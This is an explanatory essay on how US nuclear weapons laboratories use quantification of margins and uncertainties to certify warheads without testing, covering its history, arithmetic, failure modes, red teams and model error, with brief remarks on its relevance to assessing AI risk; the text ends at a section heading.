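# Quantification of margins and uncertainties: how US nuclear weapons are certified without testing, and whether the method works for other high-consequence decisions

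## Why the laboratories needed a way to certify weapons without testing them

Quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU) is the framework that the US nuclear weapons laboratories use to state how confident they are that a warhead would work. The United States stopped underground nuclear testing in 1992, so the laboratories cannot check a warhead by detonating one. Instead, analysts estimate a margin for each critical stage of a warhead's operation, which is how far the stage's performance lies above the point at which it would fail. They then compare the margin with the uncertainty in that estimate. They have grounds for confidence if the margin is several times the uncertainty, but not if it is smaller than the uncertainty, even when the best estimate is above the failure point.

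Three laboratories share the work. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, the design laboratories, are responsible for the nuclear explosive package, the part of the warhead where fission and fusion happen. Sandia is responsible for most of the other components, such as the electronics that fire the weapon. According to the National Academies' *Overview*, the opening chapter of a 2009 review that Congress requested, all three began using QMU in 2001 to support the annual assessment. In that assessment, each laboratory's director reports to the Secretary of Energy on the state of the stockpile.

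The basic comparison behind QMU is much older than the name. *Applying QMU to Nuclear Weapon Stewardship* (Raboin, 2013), a guide for newcomers at Livermore, traces it to Sir Alfred Pugsley, who recognized in 1939 that the strength of aircraft and the loads on them both vary, and that an airframe can fail where the two ranges overlap. The weapons laboratories applied this comparison to devices they could no longer detonate. Anyone who cannot run a full trial of the worst case faces a similar problem, including people who must judge whether an AI model is dangerous.

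### Certification while warheads could be exploded

The founding text of QMU is *National Certification Methodology for the Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2006), by Bruce Goodwin and Raymond Juzaitis, who were senior weapons managers at Livermore and Los Alamos respectively. It defines certification as a process that ends with the laboratory directors declaring that a weapon meets its "military characteristics" (roughly, what it must do) and the requirements of its "stockpile-to-target sequence" (the conditions it must survive between storage and use).

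For most of the program's history, that declaration relied heavily on nuclear tests. Designers also had computer codes, but Goodwin and Juzaitis write that many of the physical models in them were incomplete or inaccurate, and that the hardware limited the number and quality of the calculations. Designers often inserted ad hoc multipliers to make the output match the results of earlier experiments. Codes tuned this way worked best for a design that fell between two tested ones, and designers had little reason to trust them far outside that range.

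A test also gave designers detailed data on how the device performed, beyond whether it worked. Mortensen, Scott and Colgate (2003), in *How Archival Test Data Contribute to Certification*, describe a test as a complex physics experiment. Crews lowered the device and a rack of instruments weighing up to 300,000 pounds into a hole typically a few thousand feet deep, and the detectors had to transmit their signals before the explosion destroyed them. One measurement, the reaction history, tracked the increase in gamma rays as the chain reaction grew, and crews took it on every test from Trinity in 1945 onward. Afterwards they drilled into the debris for samples, and chemists used the isotopes to work out how much of the plutonium had fissioned. Designers could compare a prediction with all of these results and find out where it was wrong.

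Raboin points out that even before testing stopped, there had been too few tests to measure the reliability of the nuclear explosive package at any stated level of statistical confidence. For reporting purposes, the laboratories assert that this reliability is 1.0. Designers also rarely knew how far a weapon could depart from its specifications before it failed. They knew which specifications had worked and tried to build the stockpile to match. Confidence in the weapons therefore depended on building them to the same specifications, and on the judgment of people who had repeatedly seen their own predictions come out right or wrong.

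### What the 1992 halt removed

The moratorium came as the laboratories were losing other sources of that kind of confidence. Miller's *An Overview of QMU at Sandia* (2015) places the last test, on September 23, 1992, after a series of closures and cancellations. The FBI raided the Rocky Flats plant, which made the plutonium cores of warheads, in June 1989, and nuclear operations there shut down. In 1991 and 1992 the government cancelled several weapons in development, which left no active development program for the first time. According to Raboin, the first generation had learned what its weapons could tolerate from original design work and full-scale production. The laboratories lost both, along with testing, within about three years.

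The laboratories now had to determine whether an existing or refurbished weapon would continue to perform as intended, rather than design, test and deploy new ones. Goodwin and Juzaitis expected some loss of performance from manufacturing flaws ("birth defects"), aging and remanufactured parts, and they warned, based on history, of a major "surprise" in the stockpile every few years. Each repair also takes a warhead a little further from the tested design, which makes the old test result a little less relevant.

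*Quantifications of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)* (Eardley, Abarbanel and colleagues, 2005), a study by the JASON group of independent scientists who advise the government, describes three views on what to do. Some people held that testing would have to resume. Others thought the laboratories could rebuild each weapon exactly as it was first built, but this view lost support once it became clear that environmental and other constraints ruled out exact copies. A third group, small at first, believed that enough science could support certification without tests or exact copies, and its view prevailed.

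Congress and the President had already committed money to certifying weapons without testing them. In 1993 they directed the Department of Energy to set up what became the Stockpile Stewardship Program, to simulate the processes in a nuclear explosion with computer models and with experiments that stop short of a nuclear chain reaction. The Hiroshima bomb was a precedent of sorts. According to *QMU and the RRW Program*, the chapter on a proposed replacement warhead in the National Academies' 2009 review, the military used that bomb without testing it first, but it was far simpler than any weapon in the present stockpile.

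Stewardship drew on several kinds of evidence, and each had an obvious gap:

- Experiments without nuclear yield show how the early stages behave. In a hydrodynamic test, for example, engineers detonate the high explosive around a metal that stands in for plutonium, while electrified pins and X-ray-like images record how the metal moves. Mortensen and colleagues call these tests the cornerstones of design for the primary, the fission stage that drives the rest of the weapon. They cannot reach the nuclear explosion itself.
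- Simulation codes cover the part that the experiments cannot reach. With far faster computers and better physical models, the laboratories hoped to rely less on ad hoc multipliers and to predict beyond the tested range as well as within it. Someone then has to show that the predictions deserve belief.
- Archived test data provide the main check on the codes for the nuclear stages. The record is large, with nearly 1,200 US tests since 1945, but thin where it matters. Eardley and colleagues found that it often had little breadth for a specific function in a specific weapon type, and that the instruments had mostly captured global quantities such as total yield.
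- Expert judgment ties the rest together. It had come largely from testing, and new designers would have to acquire it some other way.

The archive is so thin that, in the view of Eardley and colleagues, the data could not support confident statistics even if testing resumed. A few more explosions would have been informative, but they would not have made it possible to calculate a primary's reliability from a count of successes and failures.

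Sandia National Laboratories, which is responsible for some 97 percent of a weapon's non-nuclear components, has continued to test components since the moratorium. It can usually test enough full-scale components to use ordinary statistics. It was mostly the design laboratories that needed a new method, which explains much about the form QMU first took.

### From the "sandbox" to a common method, 1997 to 2003

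The design laboratories had four kinds of evidence but didn't know how to combine them or which experiment to fund next. Eardley and colleagues describe the years after 1993 as frustrating for the laboratories, which struggled to see how any amount of science could maintain confidence in the stockpile. To many outsiders the research looked like "a giant sandbox of unfocused level-of-effort work". Some programs dealt with specific defects in particular weapons, but they had no clear relation to the rest of the work.

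In 1997 an advisory committee at Livermore thought the individual research projects were outstanding but the overall strategy was incoherent. It proposed that the laboratory keep a running set of "Blue Books" that would quantify how relevant each project was to actual stockpile problems, rank the projects, state the precision each one needed, and provide for peer review and joint work between laboratories. The committee expected the early editions to be very incomplete but wanted them anyway, partly because they would help in defending the program. One of its members later took part in the JASON study, so this account comes partly from an insider.

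The request about precision already points toward QMU, because nobody can rank research by relevance without some estimate of the margin, which is how much room the weapon has before it fails. Suppose a material property is uncertain by 10 percent. A better measurement is unnecessary if the margin is large, but it may be the most useful experiment the laboratory could run if the margin is small.

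Miller traces the first explicit use of "margin" in connection with certification to a 1995 JASON study. In 1999 the Department of Energy took a different approach and organized its stewardship work into 18 subprograms called campaigns. Eardley and colleagues thought this brought some order to the research but did little to connect it with work on particular weapons.

According to Raboin, QMU was first used around 2000, when Livermore was certifying changes to the W87 warhead under a life extension program, in which the laboratories refurbish an old weapon so that it can stay in service. Raboin reports that this certification demanded more rigor and more knowledge of the weapon than earlier ones had. The two design laboratories then held joint workshops in June and December 2001 and continued them in 2002. In January 2002 they presented the approach to an advisory group of Strategic Command,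 the military command in charge of nuclear forces, and by their own account it met with general approval. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which Congress had created in 2000 to run the weapons program, later endorsed QMU as its principal method for assessing and certifying the stockpile, according to Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2006).

Goodwin and Juzaitis wrote the method down in March 2003, although Livermore did not issue the paper as a report until August 2006. Los Alamos analysts had divided the weapon's operation into stages and set a "performance gate" at each, a range within which some measured quantity must fall for the next stage to work. Livermore analysts had instead asked experts to list credible ways the weapon could fail, and drew up a "watch list" from their answers. Both laboratories then divided the margin by the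 uncertainty for every item and called the result the confidence ratio. The formal standard was a ratio above 1, but Goodwin and Juzaitis added that confidence depends on exceeding 1 significantly for all the items, not just on average.

Goodwin and Juzaitis also explained how managers could use the ratios. Ranking them shows which risks are most pressing. A research effort can stop once it has brought its ratio to the required level. They called this "closure", and the sandbox had lacked it. They report that the laboratories had already decided on one major experiment by asking which performance gate it addressed and how much confidence would rise if it reduced the uncertainty there. This is one favorable case reported by the method's own promoters, but it is the kind of decision that the 1997 committee had wanted someone to be able to justify.

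The paper is rather provisional for a founding text. It acknowledges significant differences between the laboratories in how they carried out the analysis, and promises another workshop and a revised version. *Quantification of Margins and Uncertainties*, a Los Alamos presentation (Wallstrom 2011), calls it the "founding document" but also says that QMU had "many competing interpretations", partly because the method had to serve two purposes. When the laboratories briefed the JASON group in 2004, managers generally described QMU as a way of organizing research and making it transparent. The scientists and engineers were less sure what it was. Some considered statistical analysis fundamental to it and others did not, and some feared that it would displace expert judgment.

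David Sharp and Merri Wood-Schultz of Los Alamos gave a more accessible account the same year in an article subtitled "What's Under the Hood?", published in *Los Alamos Science*'s anniversary issue, *Celebrating Sixty Years* (2003). They defined QMU as a framework that captures "what we do and do not know" about a weapon's performance, in a form people can use to deal with risk. Under this definition, the result includes what is unknown, which a bare statement that the reliability is 1.0 omits.

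### Three elements, and a detonator

Sandia came to QMU a little later and with a different background. Its analysts had spent years on risk assessments for nuclear reactors and for the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an underground repository, and they regarded QMU as a version of those methods adapted to weapons. Pilch, Trucano and Helton (2006), in *Ideas Underlying Quantification of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)*, reduce it to three elements:

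1. Identify and specify the performance thresholds.
2. Identify and specify the performance margins, meaning measures of how far performance exceeds those thresholds.
3. Quantify the uncertainty in both the thresholds and the margins.

The third element matters most. Engineers have always left margins for error, such as safety factors. But the threshold is also an estimate, so analysts who treat it as exactly known will overstate how safe the system is.

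The National Academies illustrate the arithmetic with a detonator, one of the parts of a nuclear explosive that they could discuss openly. Suppose experiments have shown that the detonator needs 100 volts to work. That is the threshold. Tests of many detonators of the same type show that the required voltage varies by no more than 5 volts. The engineers therefore design a firing system that supplies 150 volts, with a maximum variation of 10. Then:

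- Margin: M = 150 − 100 = 50 volts
- Uncertainty: U = 10 + 5 = 15 volts
- Confidence ratio: M/U = 50/15 ≈ 3.3

The margin is the distance between the best estimate of performance and the best estimate of the threshold. The uncertainty is the combined doubt about those two values, in the same units. Dividing one by the other removes the units, so that analysts can set a voltage beside a temperature or an energy. (Some of them define the margin or the uncertainty differently, which changes the ratio.)

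In the worst case, the firing system delivers its minimum of 140 volts to a detonator that needs the maximum of 105, which leaves 35 volts to spare. If the combined uncertainty were 50 volts instead of 15, the ratio of margin to uncertainty would be exactly 1, and the weakest supply would only just fire the detonator that needs the most voltage. If the ratio were below 1, the two ranges would overlap, and some combinations of firing system and detonator would fail even though the best estimates are still 50 volts apart.

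The same example shows why Pilch and colleagues insist that QMU is a methodology and not "a number or a set of numbers". If the detonators deteriorate with age until they need 120 volts, the margin falls to 30 and the ratio to 2. If instead the detonators are fine but the firing system becomes erratic and varies by 20 volts, the margin is still 50, but the uncertainty rises to 25 and the ratio is again 2. Someone who saw only the ratio would not know whether to replace the detonators or the firing system. Pilch and colleagues object that important details about the uncertainty are lost in such ratios, and they want decision-makers to see those details.

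The kind of uncertainty involved is one of the details they care about most. Aleatory uncertainty is variation from one unit or trial to the next, such as differences in manufacturing or materials. The 5-volt spread among detonators is aleatory because engineers could describe it better with longer study but would not make the detonators more alike. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, so better evidence would reduce it. If nobody had fired an old detonator in the cold, the engineers would be unsure whether the 100-volt threshold still held under those conditions, but they could find out by firing one.

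In practice, the distinction depends on how much data there is. Pilch and colleagues point out that analysts must treat a variation as a lack of knowledge when they have too few data to characterize it statistically. The detonator's 5 volts count as aleatory because engineers tested many detonators. If they had fired only three, the same figure would mostly reflect their lack of knowledge.

The National Academies caution that adding 10 and 5 is legitimate here, but that simple addition may not be valid in a more complex system, where the uncertainties may be statistical. The numbers in this example also didn't require a sophisticated computer model. For the nuclear explosive package, the uncertainties include missing physics, poorly known parameters, numerical errors and bugs in the codes. The plutonium in the primary also has a threshold, since it must reach a certain criticality before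 the primary can produce enough yield, but engineers cannot find that threshold by firing a batch of primaries. They have to estimate it from simulations, old test records, experiments without nuclear yield and their own judgment.

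## Finding the ways a system can fail and setting the thresholds

The detonator was an easy case because engineers knew how it could fail (too little voltage) and found the threshold by firing a batch of detonators. A warhead has many stages and far more ways to fail, so analysts have to list the possible failures before they can calculate anything. The National Academies describe this first step of QMU as identifying the critical performance gates. The rest of the analysis depends on the list because each margin is measured against a particular failure.

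### Why analysts treat a stage as passed or failed

Engineers have a standard way to work out how errors in a system's inputs affect its output, and gates are for the cases where it stops working. Call the output R and one of the inputs x. If x is off by a small amount δx, then R is off by roughly the slope of R at that point times the error:

δR ≈ (∂R/∂x) · δx

With several inputs, analysts do this for each one and combine the results. If the errors are independent, they usually take the square root of the sum of the squares. To be more cautious, they add the sizes instead. Eardley and colleagues point out that all of this relies on a first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces the curve with a straight line. That works well when the output responds smoothly to the input, as when a weapon's yield shifts slightly with the properties of aging plutonium.

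Their example of where it fails is a petrol engine. Let R be the energy released by burning fuel in a cylinder, and x the energy of the spark. When the spark is strong, the fuel burns and R hardly changes with x, but a weak spark doesn't ignite the fuel. Between the two is a narrow range of x, the cliff, where R rises steeply from almost zero to its full value.

Suppose the spark normally delivers 50 units of energy and the fuel needs 20 (these numbers are invented). At 50 the curve is flat, so its slope is about zero, and the formula gives an output error of about zero for any shortfall in the spark, even a shortfall of 40, which would leave the engine dead. Near 20 the formula overstates the error, because the slope is so steep that a tiny error in the spark produces an implausibly large error in the output. Adding terms to the expansion helps little, because the series converges slowly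 or not at all across a cliff. Close to the cliff, R also becomes very sensitive to the temperature and richness of the fuel mixture, and the same inputs may give different results.

The way out is to stop predicting R near the cliff and ask only which side of it the engine is on. Engineers first choose a minimum acceptable output, Rmin. The threshold T is then the input that just produces it:

R(T) = Rmin

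The engine passes if x is at least T. This simplification loses very little, because once the fuel has ignited, the energy it releases barely depends on the spark. Eardley and colleagues describe this as a loss of memory, in which the conditions before ignition no longer matter and a single bit (it fired or it didn't) approximates the result well.

The choice of Rmin, the minimum acceptable output, is admittedly somewhat arbitrary. It hardly matters if the cliff is nearly vertical, because a wide range of minimum outputs then correspond to nearly the same threshold. On a gentler slope, the choice can move the threshold considerably, and the uncertainty should include the doubt about it. The design laboratories made different choices for the minimum yield of the primary, according to the National Academies' *Comparison and Contrast of the Use of QMU*, another chapter of the 2009 review.

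### Timelines and watch lists

Los Alamos analysts begin with a weapon that works and place performance gates along a timeline of its operation. A gate usually has an upper edge as well as a lower one. According to Goodwin and Juzaitis, the edges mark the range for which an expert can supply "convincing evidence" that the weapon will still meet its requirements. An edge may therefore mark only the limit of that evidence, rather than a point where the weapon's performance would drop sharply.

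Livermore analysts begin by making a watch list of what could go wrong. They work down a "tree" of the weapon's functions and note the observable signs of each credible failure. Typical concerns include cracks in the high explosive, corroding metal, deteriorating detonators, and new parts or manufacturing processes.

This procedure had become more elaborate by the time Raboin described it in 2013. A typical warhead has about 100 functional requirements, arranged in a hierarchy, and the parameters that affect how well it meets them can number 500 or more. For each function, analysts pick out the critical parameters, consult specialists, look at the history of similar systems and brainstorm ways to fail. Then they decide how much analysis each one deserves. Raboin gives three simplified examples:

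- A material in the primary slows corrosion. Corrosion could eventually reach an unacceptable level, so this gets a full analysis. Analysts compare the number of years that would take with the weapon's age when it leaves the stockpile.
- Small variations in the primary's dimensions are very unlikely to stop the implosion from working, but they do affect the yield. Analysts convert them into kilotons and count them as part of the uncertainty in the yield.
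- Rubber cushions hold the primary in the center. Tests showed that they are very hard to damage, and even extreme changes in their properties would have acceptable consequences. Analysts skip the calculation and just monitor them.

The two approaches are likely to miss different failure modes. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2006), Livermore officials said their failure modes come from observable problems, such as redesigned components or the effects of age. A list built this way should cover cracks and corrosion well but be weak on stages that have never caused problems. Using a timeline requires someone to examine every stage, including those with no reported problems.

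A timeline can leave out failures that happen between its gates or outside them. In a 2004 review summarized by GAO, NNSA's Science Council, a group of advisers, listed as one of QMU's core assumptions that checking a simulated explosion at a number of separate moments is enough. Analysts can miss a fault that arises between two of those moments if it doesn't disturb the quantities they check at the next one. They can also miss an accident in storage or transport, when the weapon isn't supposed to be operating. The National Academies' *Use of the QMU Methodology* calls for a separate list of gates and failure points for safety and security.

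In principle, a gate can also catch causes that nobody thought of, but only if someone measures the quantity there. A meter on a spark plug will show a weak spark whether the reason is corrosion, a flat battery or wiring chewed by a mouse. For the nuclear stages, analysts have to calculate the quantity with a simulation, which includes only the causes that someone has put into it. They therefore need something like a watch list as well as the timeline.

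Eardley and colleagues wanted the laboratories to connect gates and failure modes through one formal process for all weapons, and the Science Council wanted a team from all three laboratories to agree on a reference set. When GAO investigated, NNSA had not even required the laboratories to meet regularly on the subject. In 2009, the National Academies still found the set of gates incomplete.

### The written requirement and the point of failure

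Each failure on the list needs a variable and a threshold. Raboin recommends a measurable variable close to the cause of failure. If a part breaks under load, stress is usually a better choice than load, because engineers can measure the stress at which a material fails.

The threshold is harder, because engineers often don't know where a part fails. They know what the specification requires. Diegert, Klenke and colleagues (2007), in *Toward a More Rigorous Application of Margins and Uncertainties*, a guide to QMU at Sandia, distinguish four levels that are easy to confuse. Here they are for an imaginary bracket, with invented numbers:

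| Level | Meaning | Load |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipated load | What engineers expect the bracket to bear in use | 60 |
| Required strength | What the specification demands | 80 |
| Proven strength | What the bracket has borne in tests | 100 |
| Actual strength | Where it would really break | 130 |

Miller splits the total distance to failure in a similar way. For the bracket, the margin built into the requirement is 20, the measured margin is another 20, and the margin beyond that is 30. A QMU analysis at Sandia would normally report only the measured margin, although the bracket is 70 away from failure. Nobody would know the full distance, because the tests stopped at 100. Miller notes that the total is often unknown.

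Suppose the brackets age and new tests prove a strength of only 75. The measured margin is now −5. Diegert and colleagues warn that a result like this does not necessarily mean the system will fail. The expected load is still only 60, and the bracket may be able to bear much more than 75. It is more dangerous to assume that a positive margin means the system will work. If the real load in flight turns out to be 110, the requirement was too low, and the bracket could fail despite its original measured margin of 20. Miller therefore asks whether the tests represent conditions in use and whether the requirement is a realistic measure of what the system needs, a question that also applies to the thresholds AI developers write for their models.

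Requirements at Sandia tended to be far from the point of failure because engineers added caution at every level. They assumed worst-case environments, applied safety factors to the whole system, and added more caution when they translated system requirements into component requirements. Diegert and colleagues call this "stacked conservatism" and want to replace it with quantified margins. It protected the stockpile. Tests almost never found a component that failed for lack of margin, and the failures they did find usually came from errors in production or assembly. But Sandia then concentrated on finding those errors, mostly with tests that recorded only pass or fail, and its engineers partly lost track of how large the original margins were. Sandia began trying to recover that knowledge in 2001 and 2002 by recording measured values as well. In 2015 Miller still listed failure testing, which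 finds where components begin to fail, as part of the vision for the future.

The design laboratories can't run such tests on the nuclear stages, and the old underground tests rarely took place near a threshold, according to the National Academies. Eardley and colleagues were a little more positive, describing the archive as limited but "far from empty" about cliffs. Simulations can also help, because they often start to behave chaotically as the parameters approach a cliff. But they also begin to break down there, so they are probably better at showing that a cliff exists than at locating it precisely.

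### Gates in series

A weapon works only if every stage works. The simplest way to represent this is a logical AND, in which the weapon must pass every gate. If there are ten independent gates and the weapon has a 99 percent chance of passing each one, its chance of passing them all is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 percent. To have a 99 percent chance overall, it would need about a 99.9 percent chance at each gate.

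The design laboratories don't do this multiplication. Officials at both told GAO that they make sure the margin exceeds the uncertainty for each critical factor and don't try to calculate an overall probability. The Science Council had seen no evidence that a method for calculating one exists, even in principle. The laboratories' caution is reasonable, since nobody can reliably assign a probability such as 99 percent to any of the nuclear stages, but it leaves the accumulated risk unestimated.

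The gates are also not independent, so the 99 percent figure for each gate may be wrong if analysts calculated it by assuming that the previous stage delivered its normal output. Suppose the second stage succeeds 99 percent of the time after a normal first stage but only 80 percent of the time after a weak one, and that one first stage in ten is weak. The second stage then succeeds about 97 percent of the time, so its failure rate is almost 3 percent instead of 1 percent. If 99 percent is correct for all ten gates, the overall figure can't fall below 90 percent however the failures are related, because the chance that at least one gate fails can't exceed the sum of the ten failure rates.

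The National Academies therefore require a valid analysis to be "connected" as well as complete, because barely passing one gate can change the expected performance at the next. They found this difficult in practice. In a simulation of the primary, variations in the mass and surface finish of the pit (the plutonium core) produce variations in the primary's yield. But analysts simulate the secondary, the stage that the primary drives, in separate calculations. According to the National Academies, the variations aren't carried into those calculations unless a designer intervenes.

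Treating each stage as pass or fail works only if, as in the petrol engine, a stage that passes its gate produces nearly the same output however narrowly it passed. If a narrow pass leaves the output noticeably weaker, analysts have to carry the actual values from each stage to the next in an end-to-end model. Eardley and colleagues acknowledge that this "negates the idea of a gate". They consider gates a sensible first approach, but want the laboratories to check the assumption quantitatively, by experiment where possible and by simulation elsewhere.

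Connections between failures complicate repairs too. Eardley and colleagues report that one component had an unsatisfactory ratio of margin to uncertainty, and that the laboratories adopted a design change that raised it a lot but caused a small, acceptable drop elsewhere in the system. They could see that this was a good trade because both items were on the list. The National Academies give a more worrying example. Changes that increase the margin in a weapon's yield could compromise its one-point safety, the assurance that the weapon will not produce a nuclear explosion if its high explosive accidentally goes off at a single point. Analysts who had listed only the yield would record such a change as an improvement and miss the risk to safety.

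### Failure modes that nobody has listed

The most obvious objection to QMU is that a system can have a large margin against every failure on the list and still fail in a way that isn't on it. Raboin distinguishes three kinds of "unknown unknown": an error in the estimated margin or uncertainty, an unrecognized source of uncertainty, and an unrecognized failure mode. Raboin considers the last the most serious. Analysts can guard against the first two by using a larger uncertainty, but for an unrecognized failure mode they have no margin to compare with the uncertainty.

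A full nuclear test could reveal a failure that nobody had thought to list, because the yield would be wrong whatever the cause, at least if the device failed under the conditions of that test. None of the laboratories' other sources of evidence can reveal such unforeseen failures in the nuclear stages.

Goodwin and Juzaitis call these unknowns the "most daunting issues" and propose several defenses. One is to re-examine the nuclear tests that surprised their designers and work out what happened, so that each surprise becomes a known issue. They also want peer review, outside advisory panels and red teams. They use "red team" to mean a separate group that may question every part of the design team's work and, unlike peer reviewers, may also do its own work and pursue other approaches.

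The study of past surprises has the firmest basis, because those failures happened. Eardley and colleagues wanted the laboratories to put them in a searchable database and use it to train new designers. But the archive can't contain a failure caused by decades of aging or by a part remanufactured last year. Annual surveillance covers some of this gap. The laboratories take weapons apart, test components and fly test assemblies, and Raboin reports that most formal investigations of anomalies start there, sometimes with a completely unexpected finding. Because surveillance doesn't include nuclear explosions, it can reveal an unlisted crack but not unlisted behavior in the explosion itself.

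A red team's value depends on its independence, because people who learned from the same archive tend to overlook the same things. The National Academies' *QMU and the Annual Assessment Review* reports that red teams include people from the other weapons laboratories and from outside. It concludes that an outside body could review the laboratories' approach but not do its own analysis of their results, because the expertise is mostly inside the weapons community. The National Academies strongly favored reviews by the other laboratories, which would bring different codes, methods and philosophies. Such reviews are probably as independent as possible.

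Eardley and colleagues reply more bluntly that the objection should not stall QMU or any other approach to stewardship, because it would rule out everything short of a return to testing. They add that designers by then understood nearly everything about the weapons at least qualitatively, and that the bigger danger was losing this knowledge when they retired. The first argument is right about what the objection implies, but it doesn't make the list of failure modes any more complete, and they admit that QMU may miss one entirely. The second is evidence against the objection, but it fits poorly with Goodwin and Juzaitis's expectation that the stockpile would produce a major surprise every few years. The National Academies also found that the codes still left out some phenomena already recognized as potentially important.

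A more useful reply is to estimate how often the experts are wrong. Eardley and colleagues suggest counting the US nuclear tests that surprised the people who planned them, either by missing the expected yield or by producing a nuclear yield when nobody expected one. Based on informal conversations at the laboratories, they estimate that there were about 24 out of 1,200, or 2 percent, and propose that an independent historian make a proper count. They compare this with the Space Shuttle, for which NASA once put the chance of a fatal crash at 1 in 100,000. The actual rate was between 1 and 2 in 100. A count of failed space launches might have suggested as much as 10 in 100, which is too high but far closer than NASA's figure.

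The 2 percent may be too high for the present stockpile, because some tests were deliberately run where the outcome was uncertain, and the laboratories tested and analyzed the modern weapons more carefully. It may be too low, because those weapons are gradually changing from the designs that worked. Eardley and colleagues consider 2 percent acceptable because the uncertainty in the systems that command and deliver the weapons is larger. That argument is less reassuring if the surprise is a design flaw, which could affect every warhead of a type at once instead of 2 in every 100.

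They also point out that experts knew about the Shuttle's risks and chose to ignore them, so its failures did not come from unknown unknowns. The weapons laboratories also had a backlog of known items. According to the National Academies, the laboratories explicitly applied QMU to only one performance measure for each warhead in the 2007 annual assessment, the yield of the primary compared with the minimum that the secondary needs.

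## Estimating the margin and the uncertainty around it

To compare the primary's yield with the minimum the secondary needs, analysts must have a best estimate and an uncertainty for each. How they get these numbers depends on how much of the system they can test.

### What tests can supply

When engineers can test many complete units under realistic conditions, they can use ordinary statistics. Sandia's analysts might ask whether they are 95 percent confident that at least 99 percent of units meet a requirement. In the method Miller describes, they first estimate the performance level that 99 percent of units reach. Then they calculate a more pessimistic figure, the tolerance bound, which allows for the size of the sample. The margin here is the distance from the requirement to the estimate, and the uncertainty is the distance from the estimate to the bound.

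Small samples make the bound unreliable. Miller gives an example of two samples of 15 units from the same population, where the measured quantity must stay below a limit. The averages are almost equal, at 5.02 and 5.05, but the standard deviations, which measure the spread, are 0.216 and 0.261. For a bell-shaped distribution, the standard formula for 15 units puts the bound 3.52 standard deviations above the average, which gives bounds of 5.78 and 5.97. If the limit were 5.9, the first sample would pass and the second would fail, purely by chance.

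A larger margin also reduces the number of tests needed. In another of Miller's examples, engineers need 13 tests to have an 80 percent chance of demonstrating that a component meets its requirement when the margin is 1.5 units, and 110 tests when the margin is 0.375 units.

Tests of complete weapons are rare even when no nuclear explosion is involved. *Overview of Verification, Validation, Uncertainty Quantification, and QMU* (Giunta, 2010), a set of Sandia training slides, explains that some radiation tests are not allowed, crash tests are too expensive, fuel fires harm the environment, and few units are available for annual surveillance. Engineers therefore test components and subassemblies, and use simulations to estimate how the whole weapon would behave. According to the National Academies, engineers can check many of these simulations against full-system tests, but not the ones that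 predict how a component would survive a nearby nuclear explosion.

With little data, engineers may have to settle for a margin and an uncertainty without a probability. Giunta gives the example of voids in a material, which must not exceed a certain size. If engineers have measured many voids, they can estimate the probability that one is too large. If they know only the smallest and largest plausible sizes, they have no basis for a probability, but they can still calculate a margin and an uncertainty and track how both change over time.

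Analysts also have to choose the conditions for the estimate. Raboin tells new analysts at Livermore to use the worst conditions the weapon must survive, usually "old and cold", rather than an average of the likely ones.

For the nuclear stages, analysts calculate the margin with a simulation code and estimate the uncertainty from the code and any relevant experiments. Engineers who fire 15 detonators can learn about uncertainty from the spread in the results, but running a code 15 times with the same inputs gives the same answer each time. Analysts therefore have to vary the inputs to learn anything about uncertainty, and they must also allow for the code being wrong.

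### Why a simulated result is uncertain

The National Academies trace the doubt about a simulated result to at least three sources:

- **Material properties.** Nobody knows exactly how strong a metal is or how readily a nucleus absorbs neutrons. Raboin gives 5 to 10 percent as the typical uncertainty in a material property.
- **Differences between the device as built and as modeled.** Real parts differ from the drawings in shape and composition. Raboin says that fabrication is typically the largest source of uncertainty.
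- **Differences between the code and reality.** These include model error, which is the gap between the laws of nature and the equations in the code, as well as numerical errors and bugs.

Analysts can study material properties and manufacturing differences by changing the code's inputs. This doesn't work for model error, because a phenomenon missing from the equations is missing from every run. Raboin lists six sources of uncertainty, including errors in the experiments.

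The National Academies' 2009 review named five limits on the accuracy of the weapon codes:

1. They left out some physical phenomena.
2. They represented others only crudely.
3. Even the best supercomputers were too small and slow to run the best physics models at a fine enough resolution. (A simulation divides the device into small cells, and its answer should settle down as the cells get smaller.)
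4. The data that go into the physics models were imprecise.
5. There were few experimental data for checking the results.

The laboratories used four adjustable parameters, or "knobs", where they lacked detailed understanding. Analysts set each knob so that the simulation matched important features of old nuclear tests and of experiments on similar devices. The knobs resemble the ad hoc multipliers that designers used before 1992. According to the National Academies, the knobs together represent the largest gap in scientific understanding of a nuclear explosion.

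It was also hard to find out why a simulation disagreed with a test, because the laboratories did not separately estimate the errors from coarse cells, bugs and crude models of small-scale physics. Analysts could therefore blame the physics for an error that came from the cells, and the National Academies warn that such mistakes lead to costly wasted effort. Giunta reports that almost every major study that checked Sandia's simulations found at least one serious error in the mathematics or the physics. In the worst case, the code converged on a wrong answer.

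### Why agreement with past tests does not settle the next prediction

Comparing a model's predictions with experiments is the only way to measure its error. But this gives the error only for experiments already done, and the National Academies found no clear way to use it to estimate the error of a new prediction.

Suppose engineers have a model of the petrol engine that ignores how poorly fuel evaporates in the cold, and it is accurate to within 2 percent in all 50 summer test runs. Its error in January could still be much larger, because the omitted effect was negligible in every test but may decide whether the engine starts in the cold. More summer runs wouldn't help the engineers estimate that error. They have to judge whether January is similar enough to summer in the ways that matter, which requires some idea of what the model leaves out.

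An aging or refurbished warhead poses the same problem, since it is close to a tested design but not identical to it. The National Academies conclude that judging how close a new problem is to past experience depends heavily on experts. They also note that the process is circular, because analysts use the codes to identify which uncertainties matter most, then use the results to decide how to improve the same codes.

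The two design laboratories approached model error differently. Los Alamos concentrated on one weapon at a time. Its analysts varied inputs such as the mass of the pit and recorded how much the simulated yield of the primary changed. Livermore tried to develop one model that would explain the test results for many primaries.

The Los Alamos approach shows how sensitive a particular weapon is to its inputs, provided the code gets that sensitivity right. The National Academies note that people often assume it does without saying so, even when they know the code is imperfect. Livermore's approach is stronger on model error because it also provides evidence about the model itself. If analysts can adjust four parameters and have only four measurements from one test, they can probably match all four and learn nothing about the model's error. If the same parameter values have to match 20 tests of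 different devices, the remaining mismatches give some idea of how wrong the model is. They still can't show how the model would do on a device unlike any of the 20.

Pilch and colleagues suggest a way to depend less on the absolute accuracy of a code. Analysts can calculate the difference between a weapon's old and refurbished designs, instead of predicting the refurbished weapon's yield from scratch, and use that difference to support a claim that nothing has become significantly worse. Many errors should affect both calculations about equally and cancel out, but they won't cancel if the design change involves the physics that the code gets wrong.

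### Two meanings of 90 percent

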